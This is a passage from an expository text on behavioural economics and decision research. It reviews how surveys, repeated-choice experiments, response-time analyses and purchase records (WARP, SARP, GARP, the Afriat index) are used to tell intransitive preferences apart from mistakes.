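One of these polls was suitable for finding cycles. It began with a group of three divisions, each of which gave 80 percent to one issue and 10 percent to each of the others. The software then made three more groups by moving all three divisions a quarter, half and three quarters of the way toward the respondent's ideal. The respondent compared all three pairs within each of the four groups. The groups shared no questions, so a respondent who chose at random would avoid a cycle in all four with probability 0.75⁴, or 32 percent, and would have at least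 one cycle 68 percent of the time.

Of the 76 participants, 7 (9 percent) had at least one cycle. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 percent. One participant made the following choices, where each division lists the percentages for the three issues.

| Offered | Chosen |
|---|---|
| 42, 32, 26 or 25, 50, 25 | 25, 50, 25 |
| 42, 32, 26 or 25, 32, 43 | 42, 32, 26 |
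| 25, 50, 25 or 25, 32, 43 | 25, 32, 43 |

The figures fit someone whose ideal division was 30, 40 and 30. Each of the three options is already three quarters of the way to that division, with somewhat too much for one issue and too little for the others. Such a person might reasonably have found all three about equally good, but the poll required a choice. Amster and colleagues left out an indifference option because they feared that respondents would use it to avoid thinking.

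Many participants who never had a cycle still changed their ranking from one group to the next. Only 26 of the 76 ranked the three options in the same order in all four groups. These changes do not violate transitivity, since the groups contained different divisions, and a person may rank three extreme budgets one way and three moderate ones another. A count of cycles can therefore miss a good deal of variation in how people choose.

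The 9 percent also leaves out people who were not paying attention. Each poll had two attention checks in which one option was the respondent's own ideal, and Amster and colleagues excluded anyone who rejected it. Across all the polls with three issues, 31 percent of participants failed. If that share applied here and those people had answered at random, about 28 percent of the unfiltered sample would have given intransitive answers.

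### The surveys side by side

The table leaves out Radcliff's figures. The last column gives the error rate at which people with a strict ranking would produce the observed result. This rate puts surveys of different lengths on a common scale, whether or not mistakes are the real cause of the intransitive answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Triads each | Ties | Respondents with a violation | Random answerers with a violation | Equivalent error rate |
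|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and Kiewiet, four candidates | 1,500 | 4 | Not offered, but recorded | 3.3% | 62.5% | 1.1% |
| Brady and Ansolabehere, five candidates | 611 | 10 | Not offered, but recorded | About 7% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| Brady and Ansolabehere, six candidates | 307 | 20 | Not offered, but recorded | Over 20% | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Amster and colleagues, budgets | 76 | 4 | Not allowed | 9% | 68.4% | 2.5% |
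| Tyumeneva and Vergeles, motives | 250 | 27 | Not allowed | 39% | Over 92% | 5.3% |
| Tyumeneva and Vergeles, motives | 94 | 27 | Offered | 41% | Over 99% | |
| Tyumeneva and colleagues, motives | 247 | 9 | Offered | 32% | Over 99% | |
| Tyumeneva and colleagues, age, height and weight | 247 | 3 | Offered | At most 8% | 89% | |

The benchmarks for the motive surveys are approximate. Any 27 triads of the kind Tyumeneva and Vergeles used include nine that share no questions, and someone answering by coin toss would have no cycle in any of those nine only 7.5 percent of the time. Where students could declare a tie, the benchmark assumes that they picked each of the three answers equally often. The figure for age, height and weight is an upper limit because the paper reports only the share of triads that were intransitive. With three triads per student and 2.6 percent of all triads intransitive,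 at most 7.8 percent of students can have an intransitive triad.

The equivalent error rates for the voters are too low, because people who declined to choose had fewer chances to contradict themselves. The rate for the six-candidate sample is also a minimum because the only published figure is "over 20 percent".

### Why the rates differ

The number of alternatives explains most of the difference between the two smallest election surveys. With an error rate of just over 1 percent, 3.3 percent of voters would have a cycle among four candidates and 7 percent among five. This supports Alvarez and Kiewiet's suggestion that the rate in their survey might be lower because there were fewer candidates.

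The number of questions cannot explain how many students gave intransitive answers in the motive surveys. If students had made mistakes as rarely as the voters asked about five candidates, at most 28 percent would have made any mistakes in 27 answers, and only those students could have had a cycle. But 39 percent had a cycle, so the students were either less careful than the voters or less sure of their preferences.

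Familiarity probably makes preferences among candidates more consistent. Alvarez and Kiewiet argue that people form stable impressions of other people more readily than of policies or lotteries, so preferences among real candidates should be unusually consistent. Politicians also fall into a fairly clear order from left to right. In their survey, 59 percent of the voters who could rank three or more candidates had preferences that fitted such an order, with support falling off on either side of a favorite. By comparison, 33 percent of the possible strict rankings of four candidates (8 of 24) fit it. Conflict between attributes produced the cycles in May's experiment, and a person who judges everything on one dimension faces no such conflict. Interest in a subject and fear of exams have no such obvious common scale.

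Intransitive answers are also more common when respondents like the alternatives about equally, and this effect is easy to confuse with that of unfamiliarity. The students who gave intransitive answers tended to rate their reasons similarly, and the budget cycle above involved three divisions that were all near the respondent's ideal. A survey could find more cycles just by choosing such alternatives.

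The treatment of ties affects the totals, and the effect is hard to correct for afterward. The California answers yield an intransitivity rate of 3.3 percent or 8.7 percent, depending on whether incomplete rankings count as intransitive. In the budget poll, any respondents who were indifferent had to guess. Tyumeneva and Vergeles let their second group of students report ties, but their stricter rule could count genuine ties as violations.

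The samples and the rules for excluding people also differ. Students answering for course points may have less reason to concentrate than voters talking about an election at most ten days away. The budget poll used a panel that the polling company tried to match to the Israeli population, but polls of that type excluded nearly a third of participants. Tyumeneva and Vergeles dropped 25 of 275 students for answering unrealistically fast, while Alvarez and Kiewiet report no such screening.

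## Telling intransitive preferences from mistakes

Small error rates could explain most of the cycles in the surveys above, but that does not prove that errors caused them. A voter with one cyclic triad may have made a mistake, or may really prefer Davis to Bustamante, Bustamante to Schwarzenegger and Schwarzenegger to Davis. To find out which, psychologists and economists have repeatedly asked the same people the same questions. They have mostly used gambles, because they can set the odds and prizes to provoke a cycle. After more than fifty years they still disagree about the statistics. The best estimates suggest that a minority of people do have intransitive preferences over such gambles, though the size of that minority varies a lot between experiments.

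### Tversky's gambles

The argument began with Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles that each paid a prize or nothing. The table shows the gambles with the prizes Regenwetter and colleagues converted to 2007 dollars when they repeated his experiment.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
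| c | 9 in 24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Participants saw each chance of winning as a slice of a wheel. The slices for neighboring gambles differ by only 15 degrees, while the prizes differ by $1.40, which is easy to see. Someone who ignores such a small difference in chances will prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the slices for a and e differ by 60 degrees, so the same person may give the chances more weight and choose e. The employer in Tversky's example, who treats IQ scores within three points as equal, follows the same rule.

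Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Since people often changed their answers, he counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time. Some participants' majority choices formed cycles, and he concluded that individuals can be systematically intransitive. Because he picked participants who seemed prone to cycles, his results can show at most that such people exist, not how common they are.

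### Majority choices

Tversky's criterion is weak stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she must also choose A over C at least half the time.

People can fail this test without having a single intransitive preference. Suppose a population consists of three equal groups, each with its own ranking.

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
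|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Share choosing the first-named | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose a third of respondents rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Each respondent's preferences are transitive, but a majority prefers A to B and B to C while only a third prefer A to C. One person's repeated choices can show the same pattern if their ranking changes from day to day. Tversky's participants made each choice 20 times, so they too could have failed a test of transitivity by switching between rankings.

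Indifference can also look like intransitivity, however often the researcher repeats the questions. If Nora doesn't care which of five gambles she gets and tosses a coin every time, chance decides the majority winner in each pair. Leaving ties aside, her majority choices will contain a cycle 88.3 percent of the time, the same rate as if she had answered each question once.

A significance test should catch this, because all her choice rates would be close to one half. But in 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky's test relied on the wrong statistical distribution. His hypothesis was a set of inequalities, to which the standard chi-square tables do not apply. With the correct distribution, only one of the violations he reported was significant.

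Few researchers noticed the correction to Tversky's article. By 2011, Regenwetter and colleagues had counted more than 600 citations of the article over twenty years and fewer than 25 of the correction. At least 110 studies published after the correction still reported that Tversky had demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice more generally. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion, but none of the models it compared allowed for a person who switches between rankings.

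### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a test that lets a person's ranking change from one question to the next. Write P(A,B) for the probability of choosing A over B. Any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B, since otherwise A would be above B and B above C. So P(C,A) cannot be larger than P(B,A) + P(C,B). Respondents have to choose one alternative from each pair, so P(C,A) is 1 − P(A,C), and likewise for the other pairs. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

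P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

The three equal groups just satisfy it, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast Jim's advisor with the advisor of another student, Bob. Bob's advisor chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C 70 percent. His majority choices form a ranking, so he passes weak stochastic transitivity, but his total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, above the limit of 1. He puts B above A 10 percent of the time and C above B 10 percent, so his rankings can put C above A at most 20 percent of the time, but he picks C over A 30 percent of the time.

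With five alternatives there are 20 such inequalities, two for each triad. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied them to Tversky's eight participants, six violated at least one, but only one person did so by a statistically significant margin. The number of violations was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, since one participant violated six of the 20 by margins so small that chance could easily have produced them.

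They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students chose among Tversky's gambles, a similar set in which every gamble was worth the same on average, and a set with prizes such as movie rentals and sandwiches. They made each choice 20 times, and one choice, drawn at random, counted for real. Two of the 54 tests (one for each student and set of gambles) showed a significant violation, slightly fewer than chance would produce at the 5 percent level. But both violations came from the same student and were significant at the 1 percent level, which looks more like one unusual student than chance.

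The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argues in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021) that the triangle inequality can wrongly flag transitive preferences or miss intransitive ones, because it allows for changing preferences but not for mistakes. Suppose someone always ranks A first, B second and C third, but errs 10 percent of the time on A against B and on B against C, and 30 percent of the time on A against C. Their choices will match those of Bob's advisor exactly and break the inequality. This requires an unusual pattern of errors. If the error rate e were the same for all three questions, the total would be 1 − e, which is never above 1. Errors should also be rarest on A against C, because those two are furthest apart in the ranking. Gambles may be an exception, because the ones furthest apart also involve the largest trade-off between prize and chance.

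The opposite failure, missing preferences that are intransitive, is more worrying. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the reverse cycle a third of the time, and ranks the options A, B, C the rest of the time. She will choose A over B, B over C and A over C two-thirds of the time each. Those rates satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, although her preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time.

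Regenwetter and colleagues checked whether their test could detect violations by simulating answers from 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that break the inequalities. The test correctly rejected transitivity in 76.6 percent of cases. This check does not cover people like the one just described, whose cycles cancel out.

### Asking each question twice

In Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, respondents answer every question twice in a short session, with other questions in between. He assumes that their preferences do not change during the session, so anyone who gives two different answers to the same question has made a mistake on one of them. With an error rate e, this happens with probability 2e(1−e). If 18 percent of answers change, e is 0.10.

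People with rankings would then give a cycle on e(1−e), or 9 percent, of triads, which is half the rate at which answers change. If 9 percent of respondents gave a cycle the first time, mistakes alone could explain it.

Repeated cycles are much harder to explain as mistakes. At an error rate of 10 percent, someone with a ranking has a less than 1 percent chance of giving the same cycle twice. Someone whose preferences really form that cycle has a 53 percent chance of giving it twice, because all six answers must be free of error.

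A triad has eight possible patterns of answers, so two rounds have 64 possible combinations. The full model uses the frequency of each combination to estimate an error rate for each question and the share of people who hold each of the eight patterns of preference. The researcher then fits the model again with the shares for the two cyclic patterns set to zero. If the fit gets significantly worse, some people probably have intransitive preferences.

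The method depends on people not remembering their earlier answers. If a respondent makes a mistake and then repeats it to be consistent, the model will treat it as a preference.

### Gambles that win more often

David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna's experiment, in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018), gave Birnbaum suitable data. They asked 100 participants about 11 triads of gambles, twice each. In one triad, each gamble had three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

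- X paid 15, 15 or 3.
- Y paid 10 every time.
- Z paid 27, 5 or 5.

If each gamble is played separately, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. So someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Like May's two-out-of-three rule, this rule ignores the size of each advantage.

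Butler and Pogrebna found some cycles of this kind but more in the opposite direction. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated that across the 11 triads an average of 18 percent of participants preferred Y to X, X to Z and Z to Y, or the equivalent. Regret theory can predict cycles in this direction because it assumes people give extra weight to large differences between what they get and what they could have had.

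The evidence was strong for three of the triads. For the triad above, 26 of the 100 participants gave the reverse cycle both times. Birnbaum's estimated error rates for its three questions were 26, 10 and 12 percent. At those error rates, at most 4 percent of people with any one ranking would be expected to give that cycle both times.

The estimates for the predicted cycle are much less reliable. They average 11 percent, but for the triad above the model estimated 37 percent, with a confidence interval from 0 to 52 percent, although none of the 100 participants gave that cycle twice.

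Between the two rounds, Butler and Pogrebna asked the participants to rank the three gambles in each triad, which forces a consistent answer. In the triad above, 59 people gave the reverse cycle before ranking and 39 gave it afterward. The drop violates the model's assumption that preferences stay the same, and the model fit that triad badly. It is also consistent with Bar-Hillel and Margalit's observation that people may reconsider when they notice that their choices form a cycle.

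### Replications with the same gambles

Birnbaum next tested whether a few people have cycles all the time or many people have them occasionally. He gave the four triads that had produced the most cycles to 24 students in 30 short sessions. Each student answered every question twice per session, or 60 times in all. He left out two students who seemed to be answering at random.

Of the remaining 22 students, seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences in at least one triad, at least part of the time. But cycles made up only 14 percent of the estimated preferences across all 22. Only one student, for whom cycles made up an estimated 95 percent, followed the rule of picking the more frequent winner throughout.

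The older tests can miss a cycle, as another student's choices show. In the first 21 sessions the choices varied, leaning toward the safer gambles in two of the triads. In the last eight sessions the student chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X in every triad, both times. Over all 30 sessions, the choice rates for the first triad were 45 percent for X over Y, 100 percent for Y over Z and 67 percent for X over Z. These rates satisfy both the triangle inequality, with a total of 0.78, and weak stochastic transitivity.

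Birnbaum also found evidence against the assumption, in the statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues used, that each answer is independent of the others. For 21 of the 22 students, answers were more alike in sessions close together than in sessions far apart, and the pattern was statistically significant for 15 of them. The students' preferences seem to have drifted over time, whereas the test treats each answer as a fresh draw from the same set of rankings.

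In a larger experiment, 260 students answered questions about the same four triads in two sessions. The researcher analyzed 220 of them together and estimated that 3 percent of their preferences were cyclic, a small but statistically significant share. Allowing the error rate to depend on which gamble a person really preferred did not change the estimate.

| Experiment | Participants | Triads | Estimated share of preferences that were cyclic |
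|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Pogrebna, reanalyzed | 100 | All 11 | 29% |
| Butler and Pogrebna, reanalyzed | 100 | The 4 with most cycles | About 45% |
| Birnbaum, 30 sessions | 22 | The same 4 | 14% |
| Larger experiment, 2 sessions | 220 | The same 4 | 3% |

Part of the decline was predictable, because the four most extreme of 11 results should be less extreme the next time. The students in the larger experiment also had less time to develop a habit, and in some of their questions the safer gamble was plainly better, which may have changed how they approached the others. None of this explains why the 100 participants in the original experiment, which was also short, gave so many more cycles.

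The other 40 students in the larger experiment had changed their answers too often to be reliable. The same model estimated their error rates at between 37 and 39 percent and the share of their preferences that were cyclic at zero, so carelessness could account for all the cyclic answers they gave.

### Health states

Repeating every question is expensive, and some researchers have instead compared how often the two possible cycles occur. They reasoned that mistakes should produce both equally often, so a large imbalance must reflect real preferences. But if most people share a ranking, their mistakes will mostly produce the same cycle. In an experiment by Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden with 90 participants, 10 gave one cycle and 3 gave the other. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, point out that 59 participants had given consistent answers one mistake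 away from the common cycle, compared with 18 for the rare one. That ratio, about 3.3 to one, is enough to account for 10 against 3.

Schmidt and Stolpe therefore chose alternatives for which the two groups were about the same size. They asked 98 economics students at the University of Kiel to choose between treatments that differed in the risk of immediate death, further years of life, and days with migraine each week.

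| Treatment | Risk of death | Further years | Migraine days a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

Treatment B is better than treatment A on two attributes, C is better than B on two, and A is better than C on two, as with May's marriage partners. A second set of three treatments had the same structure.

Six students (6 percent) gave a cycle in the set above and eight (8 percent) in the other. People with rankings would produce those shares if they made mistakes in about 7 and 9 percent of their choices. The cycles that the two-out-of-three rule predicts were the rarer ones, 1 against 5 in the first set and 2 against 6 in the other. Neither difference was significant, and Schmidt and Stolpe concluded that intransitivity does not seriously bias measurements of how people value health. The combined split is 3 against 11, and a split at least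 that uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time if both cycles were equally likely. There may be a slight lean toward the cycle that the rule does not predict, but there is no sign that students used the rule, which the treatments were designed to provoke.

### Response times

Researchers can also classify the same answers differently. In 2010 Kalenscher and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people while they chose among five gambles much like Tversky's, ranging from a 29 percent chance of $500 to a 41 percent chance of $400. The prizes were in play money that converted to euros at 100 to 1. Participants chose between each pair 20 times, and the researchers classed 18 of the 30 as intransitive using an index they had devised.

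*Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) compared how well several models predicted each person's choices. It placed 14 participants in models that assume transitive preferences. Six of them seemed to switch between rankings, and eight seemed to have one ranking and make mistakes. Seven other participants fell into models that permit cycles but do not require them, and the evidence was too weak to classify the remaining nine. Of the 18 people whom the original index had classed as intransitive, only six ended up in the models that permit cycles.

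Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, drew more confident conclusions by taking into account how long each choice took, which the other tests ignore. People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they are most likely to make mistakes, so mistakes tend to be slow.

For each possible time limit, their method counts how often a person chose A within it and how often B. If A's count is never lower than B's and sometimes higher, they conclude that the person prefers A. They prove that this conclusion holds for any distribution of mistakes, as long as the mistakes do not favor one side on average and stronger preferences always lead to faster choices. If they find that a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, they count a genuine violation of transitivity.

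They applied it to the scanner data of Kalenscher and colleagues and to an experiment in which 60 people each made 960 choices between gambles. They looked at closed loops of three or more gambles for which the method could establish every preference. On average, 14 percent of a participant's loops violated transitivity in the scanner data and 19 percent in the other experiment. These shares of loops cannot be compared with Birnbaum's estimates, because one odd preference can affect many loops. Rates varied widely between participants, from zero to 50 percent in the scanner data, with a median of 9 percent.

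Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence that intransitive preferences exist. There are two reasons to be more cautious.

The theorem is about exact probabilities, but the experiments provide at most a few dozen choices per pair. The example given of a genuine violation is participant 27 in the scanner data, and one of the three preferences in that participant's cycle rests on 12 of 20 choices. A fair coin comes up heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses about one time in four. Brown and colleagues classed their participant 27, presumably the same person, as switching between transitive rankings.

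The theorem also assumes that people always choose faster when the difference in value is larger, which may not be true of Jim's advisor. If she takes the same time to name the nearest building every day, then at every time limit she will have chosen the alumni center over the library twice as often as the reverse, and likewise for the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni center. The method would identify this as a genuine cycle, even though she follows a ranking every time.

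### Answers pooled across people

In many surveys each person answers only a few questions, so researchers have to work with the share of the whole sample that chose each option. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to 107 sets of pooled answers from earlier experiments, including May's. Twelve sets violated it, four of them significantly, which is about as many significant violations as chance would produce.

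Pooled answers that satisfy the triangle inequality are weak evidence that individuals are transitive. Suppose that some people share the same cycle and everyone else is spread evenly over the six possible rankings of three options. The pooled answers will satisfy the inequality as long as no more than a third of the population has the cycle.

In *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024) asked 1,042 Canadian adults about 32 subjects, including pizza toppings, travel destinations and paintings, with five options for each. Each participant saw only one menu per subject, containing two to five of the options, and about 40 people saw each menu. McCausland and colleagues point out that nobody could therefore contradict an earlier answer, and that each answer was independent of the others, which is hard to ensure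 when people answer the same question repeatedly.

Most subjects' answers almost certainly satisfied the triangle inequality. But the inequality holds automatically whenever all the shares lie between one-third and two-thirds, and pooling people with different tastes pushes shares toward the middle. Most subjects' answers also gave some support, though rarely strong, to weak stochastic transitivity. A population can fail the weak stochastic transitivity test even if none of its members would, as the three equal groups show.

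In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Shuhua Si (2026) examined an earlier experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 percent of the time. The majority choices are transitive, but the figures violate a stricter form of transitivity, which requires participants to choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84 percent of the time. Si shows that differences in taste alone could produce exactly these figures, even if everyone had a fixed ranking and never made a mistake. Another possible explanation is that people find it harder to compare a chocolate bar with a fruit snack than with another chocolate. In Si's statistical test, differences in taste explained the departures from stochastic transitivity in the whole experiment well.

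The same figures could come from a population with many intransitive people. The table compares Si's population with one constructed to include as many people as possible who prefer KitKat to M&M's, M&M's to Fruit Snacks, and Fruit Snacks to KitKat.

| Preference | Si's population | Population with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% | 3% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% | 42% |
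| M&M's, KitKat, Fruit Snacks | 0% | 16% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% | 0% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% | 0% |
| The cycle | 0% | 39% |

Both populations choose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 percent of the time, so a researcher could not tell them apart by collecting more answers of the same kind.

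Pooled answers that break the triangle inequality would be more informative, but they would not prove that anyone has intransitive preferences either. Si gives the example of shares of 90, 90 and 60 percent for A over B, B over C and A over C. These shares would be impossible if everyone had a fixed ranking and never erred. But they could arise even if everyone ranked A above B above C, provided people found A and C particularly hard to compare.

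### Surveys that ask each question once

The election and motive surveys asked each person about each pair only once, which rules out every individual-level test described here. A single answer gives a choice rate of 0 or 100 percent, so weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality reduce to checking for a cycle. The true-and-error model needs two answers to each question to estimate the error rate, and the response-time method needs many. Pooling the respondents doesn't help, for the reason the snack figures show.

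If 9 percent of respondents give a cycle in a single triad, nobody may have intransitive preferences and everyone may err on 10 percent of choices, or 9 percent may have intransitive preferences and nobody may err. Many combinations in between fit equally well.

A second round of questions would narrow this down. Let q be the share of respondents whose preferences form a cycle, and suppose that everyone has the same error rate e on every question. A person with a cycle gives cyclic answers after making no mistakes or three, which has a probability of 1 − 3e(1−e). The share of respondents who give a cyclic answer is then

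q[1 − 3e(1−e)] + (1−q)e(1−e).

If 18 percent of answers changed between the rounds, the error rate e would be 0.10, and the expected share of respondents giving a cycle would be 0.09 + 0.64q, where q is the share who have intransitive preferences. If 15.4 percent of respondents gave a cycle, q would then be 10 percent.

Asking each question twice makes the interview longer. The California survey would have needed twelve questions about candidates instead of six, and the motive surveys 54 instead of 27. Researchers could spread the rounds over several weeks, but then they could not tell a mistake from a change of mind.

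Even without a second round, the formula gives some idea of the direction of the bias. Subtracting q from the observed share leaves e(1−e)(1−4q), which is positive when q is below one-quarter. Mistakes hide some real cycles and create false ones. When fewer than a quarter of respondents have intransitive preferences, mistakes create more cycles than they hide, so the share of respondents who give a cycle in a triad is likely to overstate the share who have one.

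## Finding intransitivity in purchase records

In purchase records, economists have to work out a shopper's comparisons from the prices she faced and what she bought.

### What a purchase reveals

If Nora buys curry for $2 when pasta costs $1, economists infer that she prefers curry to pasta. More generally, they infer that a shopper finds the basket she bought at least as good as every basket she could have bought for the same money. If another basket was cheaper, they infer that she strictly prefers the one she bought, because she could have bought the cheaper one and spent the rest on something else.

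This inference assumes that she has a use for the money left over. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe a shopper who pays 3 for one item when another costs 2, then pays 3 for the other item after the two prices swap. She seems to prefer each item to the other. But she loses nothing by paying more if she likes the items equally, they come only in whole units and there is nothing else to buy. The problem disappears if she could spend the difference on something else that can be bought in any amount.

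Buying more when prices are high is not a contradiction. Suppose Nora buys two curries and two pastas in a week when each costs $2, and one of each the next week, when each costs $1. She would have saved money by swapping the two baskets. But in the second week she spent $2, and the larger basket would have cost $4, so her purchases don't show that she preferred the smaller basket to the larger one. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, use a similar example and point out that the first week might have been a holiday.

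### WARP, SARP and GARP

Economists test purchases against three axioms. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which Samuelson proposed in 1938, rules out direct violations, in which a shopper buys A when she could have afforded B and later buys B when she could have afforded A. The strong axiom (SARP) also rules out indirect violations, in which the contradiction appears only through a chain of three or more purchases. The generalized axiom (GARP) also covers chains but allows the shopper to be indifferent between options.

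Suppose curry and pasta each cost $2 on two days, and Nora buys curry on the first and pasta on the second. She has broken WARP and SARP, which don't allow ties. She hasn't broken GARP, because neither meal was cheaper than the one she bought, so she may like them equally.

| Axiom | Rules out direct violations | Rules out indirect violations | Allows ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARP | Yes | No | No |
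| SARP | Yes | Yes | No |
| GARP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some authors use the name WARP for a version that allows ties. The difference rarely matters, because two baskets seldom cost exactly the same.

GARP is important because of a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. A list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is some increasing utility function for which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. If the purchases fail GARP, no single stable utility function of this kind can explain them all, but the failure doesn't reveal why. Crawford and Pless note that a shopper who chooses badly and one whose preferences change between purchases can leave identical records.

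### A cycle in which no two purchases conflict

Suppose Nora spends $2 a day at a canteen that changes its prices daily.

| Day | Curry | Pasta | Soup | Nora buys | She could also have afforded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | Curry | Pasta |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | Pasta | Soup |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | Soup | Curry |

On Monday she chose curry when she could also afford pasta but not soup. On Tuesday she chose pasta when she could also afford soup but not curry. On Wednesday she chose soup when she could also afford curry but not pasta. Whenever she chose one dish over another, the first was too expensive on the day she bought the second, so no two purchases contradict each other and they satisfy WARP. But together they put curry above pasta, pasta above soup, and soup above curry, which violates both SARP and GARP.

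Someone with a stable cyclic preference, like the 17 students in May's experiment, could make these purchases without a mistake. The pattern can also appear when a shopper buys several goods at once. In an example from *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2019), a shopper buys some of all three goods every time. Each basket costs 22 on the day she buys it, when one of the other two would have cost 13 and the other 25. The comparisons again form a cycle of three with no conflicting pair.

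### The Afriat efficiency index

Almost nobody who makes many purchases satisfies GARP perfectly, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are, usually with the Afriat efficiency index. They count another basket as affordable only if it would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent on that occasion. Lowering e removes comparisons between baskets, and eventually the contradictions disappear. The index is the highest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP.

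With e at 0.9, Nora has $1.80 a day. The meals she rejected (pasta on Monday, soup on Tuesday and curry on Wednesday) cost $1 each, which is still less than that, so the cycle remains. When e falls to 0.5, she has exactly $1 a day and the rejected meals are no longer strictly cheaper, so the cycle disappears. Her index under GARP is therefore 0.5. The same index for WARP is 1 because she has no direct violation, so the whole gap between the two scores is due to transitivity.

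An index of 0.5 means that a shopper's inconsistency could have cost her up to half her budget. Most real violations are milder. Suppose Nora buys curry for $5 when pasta costs $4.50, and the next day buys pasta for $5 when curry costs $4.80. This is a direct violation, but if her budget were slightly more than 4 percent smaller, she couldn't have afforded the curry on the second day and her choices would no longer conflict, so her index is 0.96.

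The comparison with the smallest saving determines how easily a cycle can be removed, and the cycle that is hardest to remove determines the index. One day's purchases can therefore lower the index for a whole year. Adding purchases can lower the index but never raise it, so index values from records of very different lengths are not comparable.

### Why two goods are not enough

In 1958 Hugh Rose proved that, with only two goods, purchases that satisfy WARP also satisfy SARP, so any purchase record with an indirect violation also contains a direct one.

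To see why, suppose the canteen sells only curry and pasta, in any quantity, and that Nora's choices form a cycle in which Monday's basket is preferred to Tuesday's, Tuesday's to Wednesday's, and Wednesday's to Monday's. Divide each day's prices by what she spent that day, so that she could afford any basket costing 1 or less at that day's scaled prices. One day's ratio of curry price to pasta price lies between the other two days' ratios. Suppose it is Monday's. Some weighted average of Tuesday's and Wednesday's scaled prices then has the same ratio as Monday's. With only two prices, this means Monday's are either both at or below that average or both at or above it.

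Suppose Monday's prices are at or below the average of Tuesday's and Wednesday's prices. Wednesday's basket cost no more than 1 on Tuesday, when Nora rejected it, and exactly 1 on Wednesday, when she bought it. It therefore costs no more than 1 at the average prices, and so no more than 1 at Monday's. She could have afforded it on Monday but bought something else, yet on Wednesday she chose it over Monday's basket, which is a direct violation. If Monday's prices are at or above the average, a similar argument produces a direct violation between Tuesday and Wednesday. The same reasoning shortens any longer cycle until two purchases contradict each other.

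The argument fails with three goods because there are two price ratios to match, and there may be no average of the other two days' prices that matches both. In the earlier example, pasta was cheaper on Monday than any average of its Tuesday and Wednesday prices, and soup was more expensive.

Experiments with two goods can show that people are inconsistent but not that they violate transitivity in particular. This limits what researchers can learn about transitivity from some of the best-known data, including the large Dutch panel that Choi and co-authors studied.

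### When prices make an indirect violation possible

Even with three goods, transitivity can't always be tested separately. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2018), in *Transitivity of Preferences: When Does It Matter?*, worked out exactly when it can be. Their triangular condition applies to any three purchases, with each set of prices divided by the amount spent. One of the three sets of prices must be at or below, or at or above, some weighted average of the other two. This always holds with two goods. If every group of three purchases meets the condition, WARP and SARP are equivalent, and checking for direct violations is enough. If any group fails it, as Nora's three days at the canteen do, there are baskets the shopper could have bought that would violate SARP but not WARP.

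The condition depends only on prices and total spending, not on what the shopper bought, so it can establish whether an indirect violation without a direct one was possible but not whether one occurred.

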